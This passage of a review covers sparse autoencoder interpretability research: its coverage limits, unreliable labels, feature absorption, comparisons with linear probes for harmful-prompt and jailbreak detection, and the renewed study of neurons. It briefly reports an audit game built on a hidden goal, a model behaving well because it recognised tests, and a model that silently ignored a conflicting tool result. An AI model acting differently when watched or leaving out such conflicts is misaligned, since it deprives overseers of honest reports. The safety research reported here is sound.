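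Gemma Scope let researchers trace a computation through a whole model, whereas earlier work on large models had mostly covered a single layer. It also let them check a company's claims about SAEs for themselves. Lieberum and colleagues encouraged such work by listing open problems, including whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts and whether they improve on fair baselines in practical tasks. DeepMind's own team later used Gemma Scope in the tests that led it to give SAE research lower priority. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the successor, Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 and which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

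### Missing boroughs and dark matter

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They then searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that concepts that appear more often in text were much more likely to have one. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was roughly one over the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have that chance.

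Chris Olah, who leads much of this research at Anthropic, estimated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that there were at least a hundred times more features to find. The largest dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also give information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah compared the rarest features to dark matter, which astronomers know only by its effects. OpenAI thought that a full map of a leading model might take billions or trillions of latents. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model. Conjecture had given a similar warning about a model with 31 million parameters.

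A concept without its own latent can still be represented by a combination of others. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone who cares about one subject can also train an SAE on text about that subject. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post from 2024, had trained one on chess data and found only chess latents. This approach works well for people who know what they are looking for, but it doesn't help with the original safety hope of a complete list, which was supposed to include dangers that nobody had thought of.

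The post's main author, whose own team had trained SAEs in 2023, doubted that SAEs find even important features consistently. Anthropic had published 22 safety-related latents from its smallest dictionary, and the author could match only 7 of them to published latents from the largest. A commenter replied that the published lists weren't exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a full search would find more matches. The reply is fair, but neither side had access to the dictionaries to check.

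### Labels that promise too much

The same critic had a stronger objection to the labels. Researchers usually name a latent after the text that activates it most strongly. The critic estimated from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activations were strong enough for the label to fit, and that typical text activating the latent had nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model, and that setting very weak ones to zero can make latents more specific while making reconstruction only slightly worse.

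This matters less for steering, which pushes a latent to a high value, where the label fits. But a monitor that shut a system down whenever the code-error latent was active would give constant false alarms, and a higher threshold would make it miss real errors.

Latents also fail to activate on some text that their labels seem to cover. In July 2024 Anthropic's team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 snippets for their relevance to the concepts behind latents it had showcased in May. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were mostly inactive even on highly relevant snippets. The tourist latent did not activate anywhere in a passage about Angkor Wat. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. Other latents activated on some of the missed text, so a group of latents may represent a concept together, but the team couldn't fully explain the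 misses this way.

One cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent for mathematics that stays off when a more specific latent for algebra is on. The training objective encourages this. Suppose a text about algebra adds two directions at right angles, one for mathematics in general and one for algebra, each at strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each has a total activity of 2. If the algebra latent's direction is instead tilted halfway towards mathematics, that latent can reconstruct the same activation alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse, but the mathematics latent now stays off for this text. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs don't remove the incentive, because their training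 still favours using one latent instead of two.

Tian and colleagues also measured how common such gaps are in Gemma Scope. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and had it write ten similar ones. They define the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages that also activate it. Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased in all seven SAE designs they tested on smaller dictionaries, so larger dictionaries have a drawback that reconstruction error doesn't measure.

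Only 82 (6%) of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores activated on half the new passages or fewer, though Tian and colleagues call this "many". Human raters confirmed that the missed passages nearly always matched the originals well. The test left out 79% of latents in the largest dictionaries because they were too rare or didn't activate on shortened text, so the latents it covered probably activate more reliably than the rest.

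These results are much milder than Anthropic's, and I think the difference lies mostly in what the two teams tested.

Anthropic started from a broad label such as "brain sciences", while Tian and colleagues started from the latent's own examples. A latent can respond reliably to a narrow kind of text and still miss most of what its label suggests. Many of the misses may therefore be faults in the labels, which matters to anyone who picks a latent by its label.

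### Must a latent have one meaning?

Lewis Smith, a Gemma Scope author on DeepMind's team, questioned the assumption behind the labels. He accepted that models represent many things as directions, but not that each direction must therefore stand for a single concept that a person can recognise from the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a clear job inside the program but doesn't stand for anything in the input or output. A language model might have similar latents, which no collection of example passages would explain.

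Smith also doubted that larger dictionaries always bring researchers closer to how a model represents things. For example, a model might represent coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each latent would be easy to label, but the list would hide the simpler system of six directions that the model uses. On this view, some of Olah's missing features may not exist as separate directions, because the model can work out an answer without storing a direction for it.

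He was still working on SAEs himself and didn't conclude that they were useless. Researchers only need some latents to have clear meanings to find examples of worrying concepts inside a model. Guaranteeing that a model contains nothing dangerous would require every important part of its computation to appear as an understandable latent, and none of the results from Claude, GPT-4 or Gemma came close to showing this.

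## Comparisons with simpler methods and DeepMind's change of course in 2025

Up to 2024, tests of SAEs mostly used the field's own measures: reconstruction error, the number of active latents, and how well a language model could describe those latents. In 2025, several teams asked whether an SAE beats a simpler method at a task defined without reference to interpretability, such as spotting dangerous requests to a chatbot.

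The usual cheap method for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with and without some concept. It computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w a learned direction and b a learned offset. A score above zero means that the concept is probably present. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, except that it works from the activity of the latents, usually only a few of them.

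An ordinary probe can use the whole activation, so it can pick up chance patterns in the training data. If the dangerous requests in a training set happen to be longer than the safe ones, the probe may partly learn to measure length. A probe restricted to a few latents for violence or fraud couldn't learn to measure length. SAE researchers therefore expected SAE probes to do better where the training data were scarce, faulty or unlike the test data.

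### Probing under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Many of the tasks were hard, such as predicting whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. The activations came mainly from Gemma-2-9B and the latents from Gemma Scope. For each dataset, the SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The researchers compared these probes with logistic regression, a linear probe, and four other standard methods, all using the raw activations.

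Practitioners don't have to commit to one method in advance, so the team measured how much SAE probes add to a set of other methods. For each dataset, they chose the non-SAE method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. The second test score minus the first is the benefit of having an SAE. It can be negative, because an SAE probe sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

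As the team expected, SAE probes did worse than simpler methods when data was plentiful and balanced. The more important tests covered four harder conditions: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed in kind from the training data. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement under any of the four conditions.

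Some of the apparent advantages of SAE probes shrank when the team improved the baselines. The main tests used only the activation at a text's last token. When the researchers instead took each latent's highest value over the whole text, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that also used the whole text, a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

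Newer SAE designs reconstructed activations better, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that any gain in probing was marginal and not statistically significant. Much of the engineering in 2024 had therefore improved reconstruction, which may have little to do with usefulness.

The team used the same layer for every dataset, which favours ordinary probes. If a concept has no clean direction at that layer, an ordinary probe can combine far more weak clues than a probe on 16 latents can. This is unlikely to account for the whole result.

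AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, extended the comparison to steering. Asking for a concept in the prompt steered the Gemma 2 models best. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to use the direction found by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. SAEs weren't competitive at either task, although latents had performed best in Anthropic's small steering comparison of 2024.

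### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, posted the comparison that most influenced the field. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model. The team would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to a good baseline while working in a different way.

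The task was to recognise prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a successful jailbreak, a wording that gets round a model's safety training. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, meaning that they came from other sources and included jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen. Some were harmless prompts that would fool a classifier that only looked for alarming words, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in an alarming text.

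The team scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents from the original Gemma Scope SAEs did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they transferred distinctly less well to the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

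The DeepMind team then checked whether the training data had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to matching the probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data gave similar results.

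The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 out of distribution, where the probe went from putting the wrong prompt first in roughly one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. The SAE had therefore failed to reconstruct some of the information that let the linear probe transfer so well.

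Smith and colleagues gave several explanations and guessed that more than one was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with a handful of latents. The category may also be vague, since what counts as harmful depends on who writes the rules, although it would then be odd that a linear probe transfers so well. Or the model may have the relevant concepts while the SAE learns blurred versions of them or misses some, which better training might fix.

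Their last explanation concerns the main argument for SAE probes. An SAE may have latents for misleading patterns that are as clear as its latents for the relevant concepts. If so, limiting a probe to a few latents does not favor the relevant ones.

The team had found an example of this in its own data. In an early version of the training set, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe's near-perfect score came from data that SAEs had helped to clean.

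This was the clearest success for SAEs in the post. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the text that a linear probe scored highest. In one of their datasets, for example, AI-written texts ended with a full stop more often than human ones. But they found the SAE considerably easier to use for this.

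### What the team decided

DeepMind's team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and would keep SAEs as one of its tools. It thought that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them, but it didn't call them useless or say that nobody should work on them.

The probing result wouldn't have been enough on its own. Smith and colleagues weighed it together with other groups' results on probing and steering, and with a poor result on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. They admitted that failure at any one task is weak evidence, since the task may not suit SAEs. They were more concerned by the shortage of successes. If SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases in which they beat a good baseline shouldn't have been so hard to find.

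The DeepMind researchers still thought some SAE research was worthwhile, provided that it addressed known faults instead of trying to improve reconstruction. They gave the example of the Matryoshka SAE, a new design that seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially. They also criticized the usual way of averaging interpretability scores. For example, an SAE for 1,000-dimensional activations might have 100,000 latents, of which 99,000 each respond to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, while the other 1,000 copy the activation in a form that nobody can interpret. A plain average would rate this SAE highly because 99% of its latents are easy to interpret, even though it explains almost nothing. Weighting each latent's score by how often it is active exposes the problem.

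The team had become more critical of its own work by December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described "significant tactical errors" in the team's SAE research from 2024. The researchers had measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what a small improvement made possible. They had since given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal, and now started from a concrete safety problem and tried the simplest methods first.

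Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

### Discovery and detection

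DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting something that the researchers had already defined. The researchers could write examples of it and train a probe on them, which put SAEs at a disadvantage because they learn their directions without labels. Even an SAE that had found every one of the model's concepts might do worse than a probe on such a test. But an SAE can also find things that nobody had thought to look for, as happened with base64. A probe can't do this, because someone has to choose its labels first.

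Google DeepMind largely accepts this argument. In its December post, it calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but advises researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it. This distinction is sensible, but it makes SAEs harder to test, because a discovery has no obvious baseline. Uses of SAEs since then only partly support the claim that they are useful for discovery.

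The best-known success is an audit game that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and four other teams tried to find it without being told what it was. Three succeeded. Their methods included SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which SAEs have proved useful. The game was a fair test of discovery, but it wasn't a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much the SAEs added.

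Another case did compare SAEs with a simpler method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind reported that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and that SAEs did not beat it. Here too the researchers knew which concept they wanted, so the result fits the distinction between discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones.

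By 2026 researchers had a new alternative to SAEs, even for discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The basic idea is the same as an SAE's, but with text in place of the list of latents. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, also led the 2025 probing study. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the practical reason that trained researchers still have to interpret an SAE's output carefully.

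The same work still used SAEs as a check. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The written descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. According to the paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the team then estimated how much individual SAE latents had contributed to the final answer. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, and the model had attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

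An independent check was valuable here because the written descriptions often contain invented details. But the case study doesn't compare the SAE check with a simpler one, and the new method had replaced SAEs as the way to suggest what to look for.

### The return to neurons

The case for SAEs began with the claim that single neurons are too muddled to study. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this claim was largely mistaken. Cammarata had helped find the early example, in an image model, that introduced superposition to the field. It seemed to show the network storing information about cars in neurons for dogs so that later neurons could read it back out, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it.

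Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Neurons in many current models can output negative as well as positive values, and each sign counts as a separate pole. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 for interpretability in 2023.

Part of the difference comes from how one defines a single job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who sees only the final neuron's examples might well call it polysemantic, even though it looks like one spreading idea when watched as it develops. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds, especially for weak activations.

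If neurons are this clear, SAEs lose much of their purpose. Cammarata describes an SAE as a second model that researchers train to approximate the original in untangled form and then study in its place, and this extra step makes sense only if the original is tangled.

More systematic evidence followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Even that rise may matter, because OpenAI's test on GPT-4 had shown that a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training compute. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. The sparsity result fits Arora and colleagues' earlier comparison of neurons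 with SAE latents.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. This would make a larger model's computation harder to trace by hand, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

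Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion to Goodfire's by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" in connection with both the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, so it looks polysemantic only if one considers just what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

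In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on the kind of practical tasks used to evaluate SAEs in 2025. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap list SAEs among the tools that most interpretability work now relies on, but they see a practical advantage in neurons because a model already has them, while an SAE's dictionary must be trained. However, neurons exist only in the MLP layers, while many of the best-known SAE results come from the residual stream.
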